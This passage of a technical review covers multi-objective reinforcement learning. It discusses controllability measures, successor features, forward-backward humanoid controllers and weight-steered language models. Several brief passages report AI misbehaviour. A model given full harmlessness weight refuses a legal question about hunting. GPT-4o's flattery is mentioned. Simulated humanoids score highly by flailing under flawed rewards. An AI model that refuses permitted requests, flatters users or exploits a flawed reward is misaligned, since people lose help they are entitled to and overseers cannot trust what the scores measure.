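The researchers propose measuring controllability with a rank correlation for each objective. They gave the agent 30 sets of weights, ranked them by the weight on one objective, and checked whether the returns for that objective followed the same order. Like Kendall's tau, the correlation runs from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order. The faulty courier would get a strongly negative score.

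| Game | Objective | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clearing several lines at once | 0.87 |
| Tetris | Dropping pieces quickly | 0.73 |
| Tetris | Rotating pieces | 0.70 |
| Snake | Avoiding collisions | 0.96 |
| Snake | Eating food | −0.16 |
| Snake | Eating other snakes' remains | −0.66 |
| Battle arena | Gaining experience | 0.74 |
| Battle arena | Avoiding death | 0.52 |
| Battle arena | Destroying towers | 0.06 |

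The Snake agent usually ate fewer remains when the weight on eating them was higher. The researchers suspect a fault in the reward. Eating remains earned only 0.01 points while a collision lost 1, and a higher weight on remains leaves less weight for avoiding collisions. A snake that keeps crashing may have fewer chances to eat, though nobody tested this explanation. The correlations for food and towers are too close to zero to show a relation between weight and behaviour.

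Even a perfect agent would not always score 1. If the original courier always takes the best of its three routes, the rank correlation between the weight on speed and the resulting speed is about 0.94, because many different weights lead to the same route. With three objectives, the return for one also depends on how the other two share the remaining weight. The Tetris agent may therefore be closer to perfect than its scores suggest. However, rank correlation ignores the size of the response, so an agent could score 1 even if its speed rose only from 7.00 to 7.01 as the weight went from 0 to 1.

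The fixed-reward agents tended to reach better outcomes, though the controllable ones covered a wider range of outcomes. The gap was largest in the battle arena, where expected utility was 2.31 for the fixed-reward PPO agent and 1.69 for the controllable agent. The agent that trained on changing weights without seeing them scored 1.65, so most of the gap seems to come from training on many trade-offs rather than from responding to them. The difference was tiny in Snake, and the controllable agent did slightly better in Tetris. Alegre and colleagues likewise found that training with fixed weights improved faster, and they expect longer training to narrow the gap.

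### Objectives that cancel out

Ambadkar and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to combining the objectives too early. Their method, D3PO, changes the order of two steps in PPO. To keep training stable, PPO uses clipping, which limits how much one batch of experience can change the policy. Typically, once an action has become 20% more likely than it was at the start of the batch, clipping removes any incentive to make it more likely still, but training can still make it less likely.

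Suppose an action has an advantage of +1 for speed and −0.9 for care, with equal weights, and has already become more than 20% more likely. Ordinary PPO adds the objectives first:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.9) = 0.05

The total is positive, so PPO drops it and the update is zero. D3PO applies the limit to each objective separately and then adds the results. It drops the +1 for speed but keeps the −0.9 for care, which contributes −0.45 and pushes the action's probability back down.

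Ambadkar and colleagues describe this as preserving a learning signal that combining the advantages early destroys. They report that adding the advantages first cancels up to 50–65% of their total size, and that the objectives pulled the policy in opposite directions in 30–55% of training steps. These figures overstate the problem, because their proof shows that the two methods make identical updates whenever the limit is not active, however much the objectives cancel. In the example, the action is slightly good for a customer with equal weights, so making it less likely is better described as extra caution than as a more accurate signal.

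The change did help in their experiments. The table shows the hypervolume (in hundreds of thousands) for three simulated robots:

| Robot | Advantages added first | Each rescaled, then added | Each clipped, then added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 1.50 | 2.67 | 3.76 |
| Hopper | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| Ant | 1.53 | 1.60 | 1.91 |

With early combination, the humanoid ended up with a single outcome for all weights. The same happened when the researchers kept the new order but removed D3PO's other component, a penalty for behaving too similarly under different weights:

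penalty = (KL(policy at w ‖ policy at w′) − α · distance between w and w′)²

KL again measures how different two probability distributions are, and α sets the target for that difference. If two sets of weights are 0.2 apart and α is 1, two identical policies incur a penalty of 0.04. The penalty makes the policy respond to the weights, but it doesn't depend on whether the response is in the right direction, so the faulty courier would avoid it too. It also penalises identical behaviour when the best behaviour is the same for both sets of weights, as it is for the original courier between weights of 0.40 and 0.60. Ambadkar and colleagues expect the ordinary reward to outweigh the penalty in such cases.

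*One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the order of the steps on humanoids in two other simulation systems. Users could adjust five aspects of walking style, such as arm swing and step width, while the reward for walking as instructed had a fixed weight. The researchers measured hypervolume, how strongly each aspect responded to its own weight, and how much changing that weight disturbed the other four. A response of 0.45 means that raising a weight by 0.1 raises the matching score by 0.045 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

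| System | What training combines | Response | Disturbance | Hypervolume | Walking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions | Rewards | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| ProtoMotions | Advantages | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| ProtoMotions | Clipped objectives | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| MimicKit | Rewards | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| MimicKit | Advantages | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
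| MimicKit | Clipped objectives | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.86 |

No method did best in every comparison. Combining the rewards at the very start gave by far the widest range in ProtoMotions but not in MimicKit, and it disturbed the other aspects more in both systems. The last two rows for each system are the most relevant to D3PO because they differ in whether the clipping comes before or after the addition, and this order made almost no difference. Huang and colleagues did not include D3PO's penalty for similar behaviour, so they did not test the complete method. Their results do suggest that the large gain from late combination on Ambadkar and colleagues' humanoid may not carry over to other set-ups.

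### Losing part of the range

Other failures come from the weights that the agent trains on. To get more out of stored experience, *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes calculating which trade-off the agent achieved in an episode, then training on that experience as if someone had asked for that trade-off. The idea comes from robots that learn to reach places, where a robot that aims for the kitchen but ends up in the hall has still learned a way to the hall.

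*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) gives the example of a one-legged robot that should balance speed against energy use but falls over after a few dozen steps. Its short shuffle has some ratio of speed to energy, but may still be a poor way to move for someone who wants that ratio. If most early episodes end like this, the relabelled data cluster around the same few weights, and the agent gets hardly any practice with the rest.

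Bonin and colleagues tested relabelling with four algorithms on nine simulated tasks, for a total of 36 combinations. Relabelling made the results worse in 19 combinations, better in one, and had no clear effect in the other 16. In the 19 that got worse, the agents lost more than a tenth of their usual performance across an average of 69% of the possible weights.

Their remedy is to mix the two sets of weights:

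weights for training = 0.75 × requested + 0.25 × achieved

If the request was (0.8, 0.2) and the robot achieved (0.1, 0.9), it trains on (0.625, 0.375). This change cut the badly served share of the weights from 69% to 6%, and 16 of the 19 harmed combinations recovered. One combination that relabelling had not affected got worse. In a separate test on one task, relabelling half of the data did no harm, while relabelling all of it did severe harm, so keeping even a minority of the original requests seems to protect the agent. All the tasks were simulated and had only two or three objectives.

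### Choosing which weights to train on

AMOR draws all combinations of weights with equal probability. With seven objectives, this gives a particular objective more than half of the total weight in only 1 episode out of 64, and more than 90% in only one out of a million. If a user turns one setting up almost to the maximum, the policy has hardly ever trained on such weights. Huang and colleagues drew lopsided weights more often, which gives the policy more training at the extremes and less in the middle.

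Other parts of training may also need to take the weights into account. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a four-legged robot with one weight for moving and another for protecting loose cargo. Training programs for walking robots often make the terrain harder when the robot covers a long distance and easier when it does not. Such a program would give easier terrain to a robot that covers little ground because its weights favour the cargo, even though the robot is right to be cautious. The researchers therefore made the choice of terrain depend on the weights.

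Training a policy on a narrower range of weights may give users better control within that range. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), which is about language models, cites earlier work in which models followed the requested weights more closely when their training covered a smaller range. If the same is true of robots, a courier company whose customers always give care a weight of at least 0.3 might get a robot that follows their requests more closely if it never trains the robot with a lower weight on care.

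## Agents that can serve a reward supplied after training

A weight-conditioned policy learns how to act under a trade-off by practising with that trade-off or similar ones. In another family of methods, the agent learns what its actions will bring about, and somebody decides later how much those results are worth. For example, the courier's fast route scores 10 for speed and 2 for care, whoever the customer is. A robot that stores those two numbers can work out how good the route is for any customer from how much that customer values speed and care.

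### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, extend this idea to every action in every state. They write the reward for a step as a weighted sum of features:

r = φ·w

Here φ (phi) is a list of measurements of the step, such as time saved and jolts avoided, and w is the list of weights. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results.

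The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the average return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Replacing each reward with φ·w gives

Q(s, a) = average of [φ_1·w + γφ_2·w + γ²φ_3·w + …]

= average of [φ_1 + γφ_2 + γ²φ_3 + …]·w

= ψ(s, a)·w

The weights can move outside the brackets because they are the same at every step. The average that remains, ψ (psi), is the list of successor features. Each entry is the amount of one feature the agent is expected to collect, with later amounts discounted.

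Suppose the courier robot turns into an alley and finishes its trip in three more steps, whose features for speed and care are (3, −1), (2, 0) and (2, 1). With γ = 0.9, the successor features are 3 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 6.42 for speed and −1 + 0 + 0.81 = −0.19 for care. A customer with weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for care values the turn at 3.78, and one with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 values it at 1.79. Neither calculation requires the robot to drive through the alley again.

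The agent can learn ψ with the usual algorithms for learning values by treating each feature as a reward. If the agent isn't given the new weights, it can estimate them from examples of the new reward using ordinary regression. Barreto and colleagues suggest using this method, for example, in a factory whose production line stays the same while the prices of its goods change. The agent keeps its predictions of how much of each product it will make and only updates the prices.

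### Choosing among stored policies

Successor features describe a particular policy. If the courier has only learned to drive fast, new weights will give the correct value of driving fast, but the courier still won't know how to drive carefully. To behave well under new weights, the agent needs several policies to choose from.

Barreto and colleagues combine policies using a method called generalised policy improvement. The agent stores a few policies, each trained for different reward weights, along with their successor features. When given new weights, it computes the value of each available action under each stored policy and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. It repeats this calculation at every step.

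Suppose the agent has two stored policies and can take action a or action b:

| Stored policy | Action | ψ | Value at w = (0.6, 0.4) | Value at w = (0.3, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | (8, 1) | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| 1 | b | (3, 4) | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| 2 | a | (5, 5) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | b | (1, 9) | 4.2 | 6.6 |

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the best value for a is 5.2 and the best for b is 4.2, so the agent picks a. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the best values are 5.0 and 6.6, so it picks b. If the weights add up to 1, the choice switches when both are 0.5.

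The method guarantees that the combined policy does at least as well, from every state, as the best of the stored policies. After taking an action, the agent could always continue with the stored policy that gave the highest value, and it switches only when another option looks at least as good. The combined policy can also do better than every stored policy. If one stored policy drives well on main roads and the other in narrow streets, the agent can use each where it works best.

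If the predicted values are wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ). With an error of 0.01, the agent could therefore lose 0.2 points when γ = 0.9 and 2 points when γ = 0.99.

Doing as well as the stored policies is not the same as doing as well as an agent trained for the new weights. A second theorem limits that gap:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · (φ_max · distance to the nearest trained weights + ε)

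φ_max is the largest size that the list of features can have in one step. If φ_max is 1, γ is 0.9, the predictions are exact and the nearest trained weights are 0.1 away, the agent loses at most 2 points. For comparison, no policy could earn more than 10 points if the new list of weights has length 1. A practitioner can tighten the limit by storing more policies, spread across the weights that users are likely to want.

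Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated building with four rooms, where an agent collected objects on its way to a goal. The agent faced 250 different sets of rewards for the three types of object, each lasting 20,000 steps. Its average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing old policies, and the earlier method's return was about twice that of ordinary learning.

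In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions also got better at reaching the other 8. But the features were the arm's distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already given the agent the quantities that later rewards might depend on.

### Re-valuing a footballer's options

In *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football*, Ide, Someya and colleagues (2026) used successor features to analyse human players in 95 matches from Japan's top league. The reward for an attacking player had three features: the value of a shot (weight 1.0), a term for losing the ball without a shot outside the attacking third of the pitch (−0.5), and whether the ball was in that third (0.2).

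In one match situation, the highest-valued movement for a player without the ball was backwards and to the right. Without changing the network that predicts the features, the researchers then raised the third weight from 0.2 to 1.0, and the highest-valued movement became forwards and to the right.

This calculation re-values the player's options but does not retrain any players. The network learned from what footballers did next, so its values are based on everyone continuing to play as they did in the data. If a whole team started running forward more often, opponents would adapt and the predictions could be wrong. Ide and colleagues call the exercise a sensitivity analysis and illustrate the change with a single situation.

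The example also shows why it is useful to change weights after training. The third feature counts each tenth of a second with the ball in the attacking third, so at a weight of 0.2, half a second there earns 1 point, as much as a shot that is certain to score. At a weight of 1.0, a tenth of a second earns the same. Ide and colleagues set the original weights by judgement, and anyone who thinks they reward possession too much can lower the third weight without retraining the network.

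### Learning the features as well

With successor features, somebody usually has to choose the features. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) avoid this by predicting how often the agent will visit each possible state.

Suppose under some policy, a courier will spend 4 discounted steps at the depot, 5 in the park and 1 by the river. If the reward is 1 for each step in the park and −3 for each step by the river, the policy is worth 5 − 3 = 2. If the reward is 1 for each step at the depot, it is worth 4. The same three predictions give the policy's value under any reward that depends only on where the courier is.

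A robot has far too many possible states for such a list, and it would need a separate list for every policy. Touati and Ollivier therefore compress the predictions into two neural networks, called the forward and backward representations:

F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ≈ how often the agent will visit s′, relative to how common s′ is in the training data

F summarises where the agent is heading if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy identified by z. B summarises what leads to state s′. Each network outputs a list of perhaps 100 numbers, and z is a list of the same length.

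The method works as follows:

1. Pick a random z, let the agent act on it and store the states it passes through. There is no task reward at this stage.
2. Train F and B to predict the visits. The predictions have to be consistent over time, so the visits expected from now on must equal the current visit plus γ times those expected from the next step.
3. Repeat with many other values of z.
4. When somebody supplies a reward, compute it for a sample of stored states. Multiply each state's reward by its B and average the results. This average is the new z.
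5. In each state, take the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. The networks' parameters no longer change.

Suppose the sample contains a standing robot with B = (1, 0) and a crouching robot with B = (0, 1), and the new reward is 1 for standing and −1 for crouching. Then z is the average of (1, 0) and (0, −1), which is (0.5, −0.5). If F for this z is (6, 1) for straightening the knees and (2, 5) for bending them, the values are 2.5 and −1.5, so the robot straightens its knees.

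The product F·z is the action's value because it multiplies the predicted visits to each state by the reward there and adds up the results. Since the policy always takes the action with the highest value, and those values correctly account for the policy's later actions, no other policy can do better. This proof requires F and B to be exact.

Touati and Ollivier showed that a trained agent could follow instructions it had never practised. In tests on mazes, a simulated robot arm and the video game Ms. Pac-Man, they gave the agent a target and added places to avoid by subtracting a multiple of the B vector for those places from the B vector for the target. The agent could also go to the nearer of two targets. An agent trained only to reach single targets can't be given either kind of instruction.

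A short list of numbers cannot describe every reward precisely. In a small maze, an agent whose reward was described by 25 numbers often stopped right next to its goal, because the method had blurred the reward across neighbouring squares. With 75 numbers, the blurring was much weaker. Touati and Ollivier expect the method to capture broad, long-range differences in reward first and local details later.

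*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact representation needs at least as many numbers as there are combinations of state and action. A 3 × 3 grid with four actions needs 36, and a robot whose joints move continuously would need infinitely many. If a representation has fewer numbers than required, its predicted values can be wrong by any amount for some rewards.

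Training may also fail to converge, because F depends on the policy and the policy depends on F. Zheng and colleagues avoid this circular dependence by learning the representations for one fixed policy and then improving that policy once. They give up the promise of an optimal policy for every reward, but across ten simulated domains their method performed 24% better on average than the original on rewards supplied after training.

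### Humanoids that accept new rewards

Researchers often call such an agent a behavioural foundation model, by analogy with language models that can handle many tasks after one long training run. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) introduced Meta Motivo, the first such model for a humanoid body, trained in simulation.

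A humanoid can move in many useless ways, and the forward-backward method alone does not favour walking over twitching on the floor. Tirinzoni and colleagues therefore added about 29 hours of recorded human movement, in 8,902 clips, to the training. A second network learned to tell the agent's movements from the recorded ones, and the agent got extra reward for movements that this network scored as similar to the recordings. The recordings show only body positions, so the agent still had to learn how to produce the movements.

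To give Meta Motivo a new task, a user writes a reward function, such as one that rewards keeping the left hand above a certain height. The software takes about 7 seconds to apply this function to stored states and another 3 to compute z.

The researchers wrote 45 such rewards and, for comparison, trained a specialist agent from scratch on each one with TD3, a standard algorithm. Meta Motivo achieved 61% of the specialists' score on average, and a larger version with 288 million parameters achieved 72%. The comparison slightly favours the specialists, because the researchers used each specialist's best result from five training runs but averaged five runs for the basic version of Meta Motivo.

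The gap between Meta Motivo and the specialists looks smaller when people judge the behaviour. Fifty raters watched clips of both attempting the same tasks, and judged that they completed the reward-based tasks about equally often. The raters found Meta Motivo's movements more human-like in 83% of cases and the specialists' in 4%. The specialists' rewards did not cover how natural the movement looked, which is also why the humanoids in BIRD could score highly by flailing. Meta Motivo gets its natural style from the recordings, so the choice of recordings acts as a second reward that the user cannot change.

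Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, brought the method to a real robot, the Unitree G1. They used 40 recordings of several minutes each and trained in a simulator that randomly varied friction, weight and other physical properties. To protect the robot, they also added fixed penalties for actions such as pushing a joint to its limit. Users can't remove these penalties by supplying a different reward.

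After training, the robot responded to rewards for moving at a given speed, raising its wrists, sitting and crouching. Adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with its arms raised. The tests on the real robot were demonstrations without success rates.

BFM-Zero does not include a specialist trained for each reward, so its results don't show how large that gap is. It compares the deployable model with an idealised version that received full information about the robot's state and trained without the random variations. The deployable model scored 26% lower on reward tasks, but was only 2% worse at copying movements and 11% worse at reaching poses.

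One likely reason is that the result depends on which stored states are sampled. When the researchers drew new samples for the same reward, they got different values of z and therefore different behaviour. With a reward for raising the arms, the agent raised them in several reasonable ways. With one movement reward, a few attempts went very badly.

A poor z can sometimes be replaced with a better one without retraining. The robot, standing on one leg with a 4-kilogram weight attached to its torso, lost its balance within 5 seconds. The researchers searched for a better z in simulation, and with it the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds.

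Two successors from October 2026 give the robot more information about its surroundings. *P-BFM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a depth camera. The policy receives information about the terrain but B does not, so the same reward always gives the same z, and the policy adapts the robot's movements to stairs or flat ground. The 40 sequences of recorded movement all came from flat ground, and the robot learned to handle other terrain by practising in simulation. Training took about ten hours on eight graphics cards.

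*I-BFM* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) added the position of a box and its contact with the robot's hands. The robot can carry, push or kick the box depending on the reward. In carrying tests it succeeded 94.3% of the time, and 89.3% after a fall. A method that relied on a separate planner succeeded 1.3% of the time after a fall. Carrying a box takes more than one simple reward, so the researchers wrote rewards for separate phases, such as lifting, transporting and putting down. The system switches between them according to the box's distance, contact and progress.

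### Rewards these agents cannot follow

An agent of this kind can follow a new reward exactly only if the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's features, whether hand-chosen or learned. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the usual procedure finds the weighted sum closest to the reward on the sampled states. If the match is exact and training was perfect, the resulting policy is optimal. Otherwise, the agent pursues the closest reward it can represent.

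That substitute can be misleading. Suppose the courier has a feature for speed but none for noise, and a customer wants it to avoid noise. The sample contains a fast, noisy street with a speed of 10 and a reward of −1, and a slow, quiet street with a speed of 2 and a reward of 0. The closest fit gives speed a weight of about −0.1, so the courier will travel slowly along a fast road even if it is quiet.

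If the new reward has no correlation with the features, the agent ignores it. Some rewards depend on things that the agent's features cannot capture. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) points out that B in BFM-Zero takes only the robot's own body as input, so it cannot express a reward about a door, a cube or the force of a contact. P-BFM has a similar limit, so a user can ask it to lie down but can't reward it for choosing a patch of grass.

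*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantees still hold when the reward is not an exact weighted sum of the features. The stored policies can still be useful for a reward that is close to such a sum, but this result doesn't help when the reward depends on a door that the agent has no way to represent.

The training data also limit what these agents can do. Touati and Ollivier's method assumes that the agent has already explored well and does not address how to explore. Meta Motivo struggles with movements on the ground, which are unlike most of the recordings it was trained on, and some of its falls and attempts to stand up look unnatural. A more precise reward would not make up for the shortage of similar movements in its training data.

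The agent also needs examples of the new reward, unless a user can state the weights or the target directly. A computer can score thousands of stored states in seconds if the reward is a formula, but someone has to rate the states if the reward exists only as a person's judgement. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes finding z by linear regression on such examples. If z has 100 entries, the regression needs at least 100 rated states to determine them, and more if the ratings are noisy.

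Rare events are especially hard to specify this way. If a reward is 1 in one state out of a million and 0 everywhere else, a random sample of 10,000 states has a 99% chance of missing it. Every reward in the sample is then 0, so z is zero too and the agent has no basis for choosing between actions. A user who can describe the state could use its B directly, as Touati and Ollivier did with their targets.

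### What the user can ask for

A weight-conditioned policy only lets the user reweight reward terms that its designer fixed before training. AMOR's users could make the robot move more smoothly or follow a recording more closely, but they couldn't reward it for raising an arm that the recording kept low. Successor features with hand-picked features save the agent from practising every trade-off, but they don't let the user add a term either.

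Forward-backward agents can accept reward terms that nobody thought of before training, as long as those terms depend on things the agent can represent. The reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum of familiar quantities. For example, a user could reward a robot only when its speed is between 0.5 and 0.7 metres per second and its left hand is above its head.

This flexibility reduces performance. Meta Motivo achieved 61–72% of the specialists' score. PCHC's adjustable policy performed about as well as separate policies trained for the same settings, but it had only two adjustable terms and was tested on different tasks from Meta Motivo. If a practitioner already knows which few terms users will want to change, training on those terms is probably the better choice.

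A reward is no easier to write after the agent has been trained. If P25 from the Hungry Thirsty study gave the same four numbers to a perfect forward-backward agent, the agent would still stand at the water and drink forever. But P25 would see this within seconds and could try another four numbers without training a new agent.

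## Adjusting a language model's trade-offs after training

A language model can already respond to instructions such as "keep it short" or "explain this to a ten-year-old", whereas a robot needs special training before it can respond to a request for more speed or more care. Developers train chatbots partly on the judgements of people who prefer answers that follow the instructions in the prompt, so even a single fixed reward teaches the model to behave differently when the instructions differ. Developers also use instructions to adjust a model's behaviour, as OpenAI did when it first responded to GPT-4o's flattery by changing the system prompt.

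Operators can use instructions to make requests that nobody planned for, such as avoiding jargon but keeping the Latin names of plants. But instructions are imprecise. An operator who tells a model to be "somewhat more cautious" cannot easily predict how much more often it will refuse requests, or whether "fairly cautious" would have a stronger effect. Numerical reward weights form an ordered scale, so an operator can measure how often the model refuses at a harmlessness weight of 0.6 and try 0.5 if that is too often.

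Developers can apply such weights in the prompt, in the model's parameters, or in the procedure that picks each word of the answer.

### Weights in the prompt

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Multi-Objective Control (MOC), which puts the weights at the start of the prompt. A prompt might begin with 0.7 for humour and 0.3 for helpfulness, followed by the user's question. Like the weight-conditioned robots, the model trains on many combinations of weights.

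The training objective has two parts:

c1 · (weighted sum of the objectives) − c2 · max(0, gap − φ)

The gap is the mean squared difference between the average rewards and the weights, and φ (phi) is a tolerance. The software chooses c1 and c2 again at each step, searching for an update that improves both parts.

The second part uses the weights as targets for the average rewards. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, average rewards of 0.7 and 0.3 have a gap of zero. Average rewards of 0.9 and 0.9 have a gap of (0.2² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.2, so this part favours the first result even though the second is better on both objectives. The weighted sum favours the second result, and the balance between the two parts depends on the scale of the reward models' scores.

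He and colleagues illustrate the purpose of the targets with a simulated fisherman who can catch fish or gather wood. If both take the same time and the weights are 0.6 for wood and 0.4 for fish, the fisherman maximises the weighted sum by gathering only wood. But someone who asks for 60% wood and 40% fish probably wants some of each. In the experiment, agents trained on weighted sums mostly pursued one of the two, while MOC's results stayed close to the requested proportions.

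For language, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, on 11 combinations of weights. They compared it with three alternatives. The first trains a separate model for each combination. The second, Rewarded Soups, from 2023, averages the parameters of models trained on different rewards. The third, Rewards-in-Context, puts target reward scores in the prompt and trains the model to imitate example answers. In the table, "order" is Kendall's tau between the requested weights and the resulting balance of rewards, averaged over two pairs of objectives.

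| Method | Order | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 1.00 | 14.2 | 10.2 |
| Separate models | 1.00 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.98 | 6.1 | 8.9 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.85 | 6.7 | 9.3 |

He and colleagues describe MOC as more controllable than all the alternatives, but two of the alternatives put their results in the right order about as reliably. The separate models had an easier test, with only five combinations to rank. MOC's clearer advantage is in hypervolume. It also kept its results in order for weights it had not been trained on, and it could be trained on one graphics card.

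### Which weights to practise

A developer who trains a model this way has to decide how often to use each combination of weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* shows that the best choice depends on the objectives. Training mostly with weights near 50/50 worked well for balancing harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, it left the model with a narrow range of behaviour, and training with weights near the extremes worked better.

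The paper's own method, MAESTRO, adjusts the mix during training. It regularly checks which weights lead to the lowest scores and makes them more common. The prompt describes each objective and gives the weights in words, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". On both pairs of objectives, MAESTRO matched or beat all three fixed mixes tested.

One example is a question about which animals a person can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it gives a similar list and adds a reminder to check local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer, even though hunting is legal in many places. The ends of the scale therefore depend on what the two reward models score as helpful and harmless, and a user may not agree with either.

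To test whether the training was needed, the researchers also gave the same kind of prompt to the model before this training, and its answers barely changed with the weights. A trained model covered a range four to five times as wide, even on a pair of objectives it had not practised. However, the model was again Llama-2-7B, and the gap may be smaller for newer models, which follow written instructions much better.

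### Averaging parameters

Rewarded Soups moves the adjustment into the parameters. Developers train one copy of a model for each objective, all from the same starting point. When somebody asks for weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the software combines each parameter in those proportions:

merged parameter = 0.7 · (parameter in copy 1) + 0.3 · (parameter in copy 2)

The result is an ordinary model that runs at the usual speed. To save memory, developers can train and average only adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to an unchanged model.

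Averaging the parameters of two models can produce behaviour that differs from the average of their behaviours. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its two parameters. One copy has parameters 3 and 1, the other has 1 and 3, and both output 3. Their average has parameters 2 and 2 and outputs 4. Averaging works best when the copies are similar enough for such effects to be small. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that even if every copy is optimal for its own reward, the best policy for the weighted reward may not be among the averages.

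How close does merging come in practice? Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, compared merged models with models trained directly for the requested weights. They used MODPO, a method that learns from comparisons between answers without reinforcement learning. For each pair of answers A and B, MODPO tries to satisfy

β · d = w · (A's lead in helpfulness) + (1 − w) · (A's lead on the other objective)

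Here d is how much training has increased the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. As before, β sets how closely the model stays to the reference model. Suppose β is 0.1, and A leads by 2 points in helpfulness but trails by 1 in harmlessness. With w = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5 and d is 5, so training should make the ratio about 150 times what it was at the start. With w = 0.25, the right-hand side is −0.25, so training should favour B instead.

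Each value of w requires its own training run. Tsoi and Dönmez trained six models, with helpfulness weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and the rest on harmlessness. For weights in between, they compared merging the two neighbouring models, using the nearest of the six, and using the nearest of only three. The table shows how far each method's scores were, on average, from those of a model trained directly for the requested weights.

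| Method | Gap in helpfulness score | Gap in harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Merge two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Nearest of three models | 2.01 | 2.79 |

Merging models had the smallest combined gap from direct training, but neither merging nor choosing the nearest of six models consistently matched it. Merging was far off on helpfulness at a weight of 0.9, and choosing the nearest model did badly at 0.1. In ten comparisons with direct training, there was no clear difference in five for merging and in two for the nearest model.

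This was also an easy test for merging, because the two neighbours differed by only 0.2 in weight and the target always lay halfway between them. Rewarded Soups, by contrast, has to cover the whole range by mixing models trained for opposite extremes. However, the researchers trained each model only once, so some of the gaps may be due to chance.

### Objectives that improve together

If two objectives don't conflict, a developer may not need to adjust the balance between them. Tsoi and Dönmez asked whether a developer can find this out before training. They paired helpfulness with seven other objectives and measured each pair in two ways. The conflict rate is how often the two objectives favour different answers in the training data. The correlation measures whether the reference model's more helpful answers also score better on the other objective.

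For verbosity, they trained some models towards longer answers and others towards shorter ones, which makes eight cases. The last column lists the helpfulness weights at which both scores were higher than the reference model's.

| Second objective | Who scored the data | Correlation | Conflict rate | Both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 0.98 | 3% | At every weight |
| Coherence | People | 0.91 | 7% | At every weight |
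| Complexity | People | 0.10 | 20% | At 2 of 5 weights |
| Longer answers | People | −0.16 | 23% | Only at 0.9 |
| Shorter answers | People | 0.16 | 77% | Never |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 0.85 | 18% | Never |
| Following instructions | GPT-4 | 0.88 | 16% | Never |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 0.81 | 19% | Never |

On the data that people scored, the measurements predicted the results well. Training for correctness also raised helpfulness, even when helpfulness had only a tenth of the weight, so a developer could train one model for both and skip the adjustment. Shorter answers did conflict with helpfulness, so a choice of weights is useful in that case.

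For the data that GPT-4 scored, the correlations suggested that the objectives would improve together, but the second objective got worse at every weight. This was partly because the models' answers had become long and repetitive. Some models averaged around 970 words per answer, and more than 95% of the answers repeated a four-word phrase.

The researchers then generated new answers from the same models with settings that discourage repetition, which cut the answers' length by roughly half. Scores hardly changed for the models trained on human-scored data, but both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 for the others, which fits the original prediction much better. The apparent conflict between helpfulness and honesty therefore came at least partly from how the models generated their answers.

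This doesn't settle whether the objectives are compatible. Discouraging repetition also changes the content of an answer, and the same reward model scored both sets, so the gain could come from better answers or from the reward model scoring repetitive answers lower. Tsoi and Dönmez suggest that GPT-4's scores may have been more closely tied to length than the human scores. The study used only Llama-2-7B and Alpaca-7B, both from 2023, and used Alpaca only for the GPT-4-scored data and the merging tests. The difference in results between the two datasets could therefore also be partly due to the model.

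### Adapters that train together

Merging usually combines models that have never worked as a mixture. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, train the mixtures themselves. Their method, LambdaMix, gives the model one adapter per objective and computes

parameters = original + w1 · (adapter 1) + w2 · (adapter 2)

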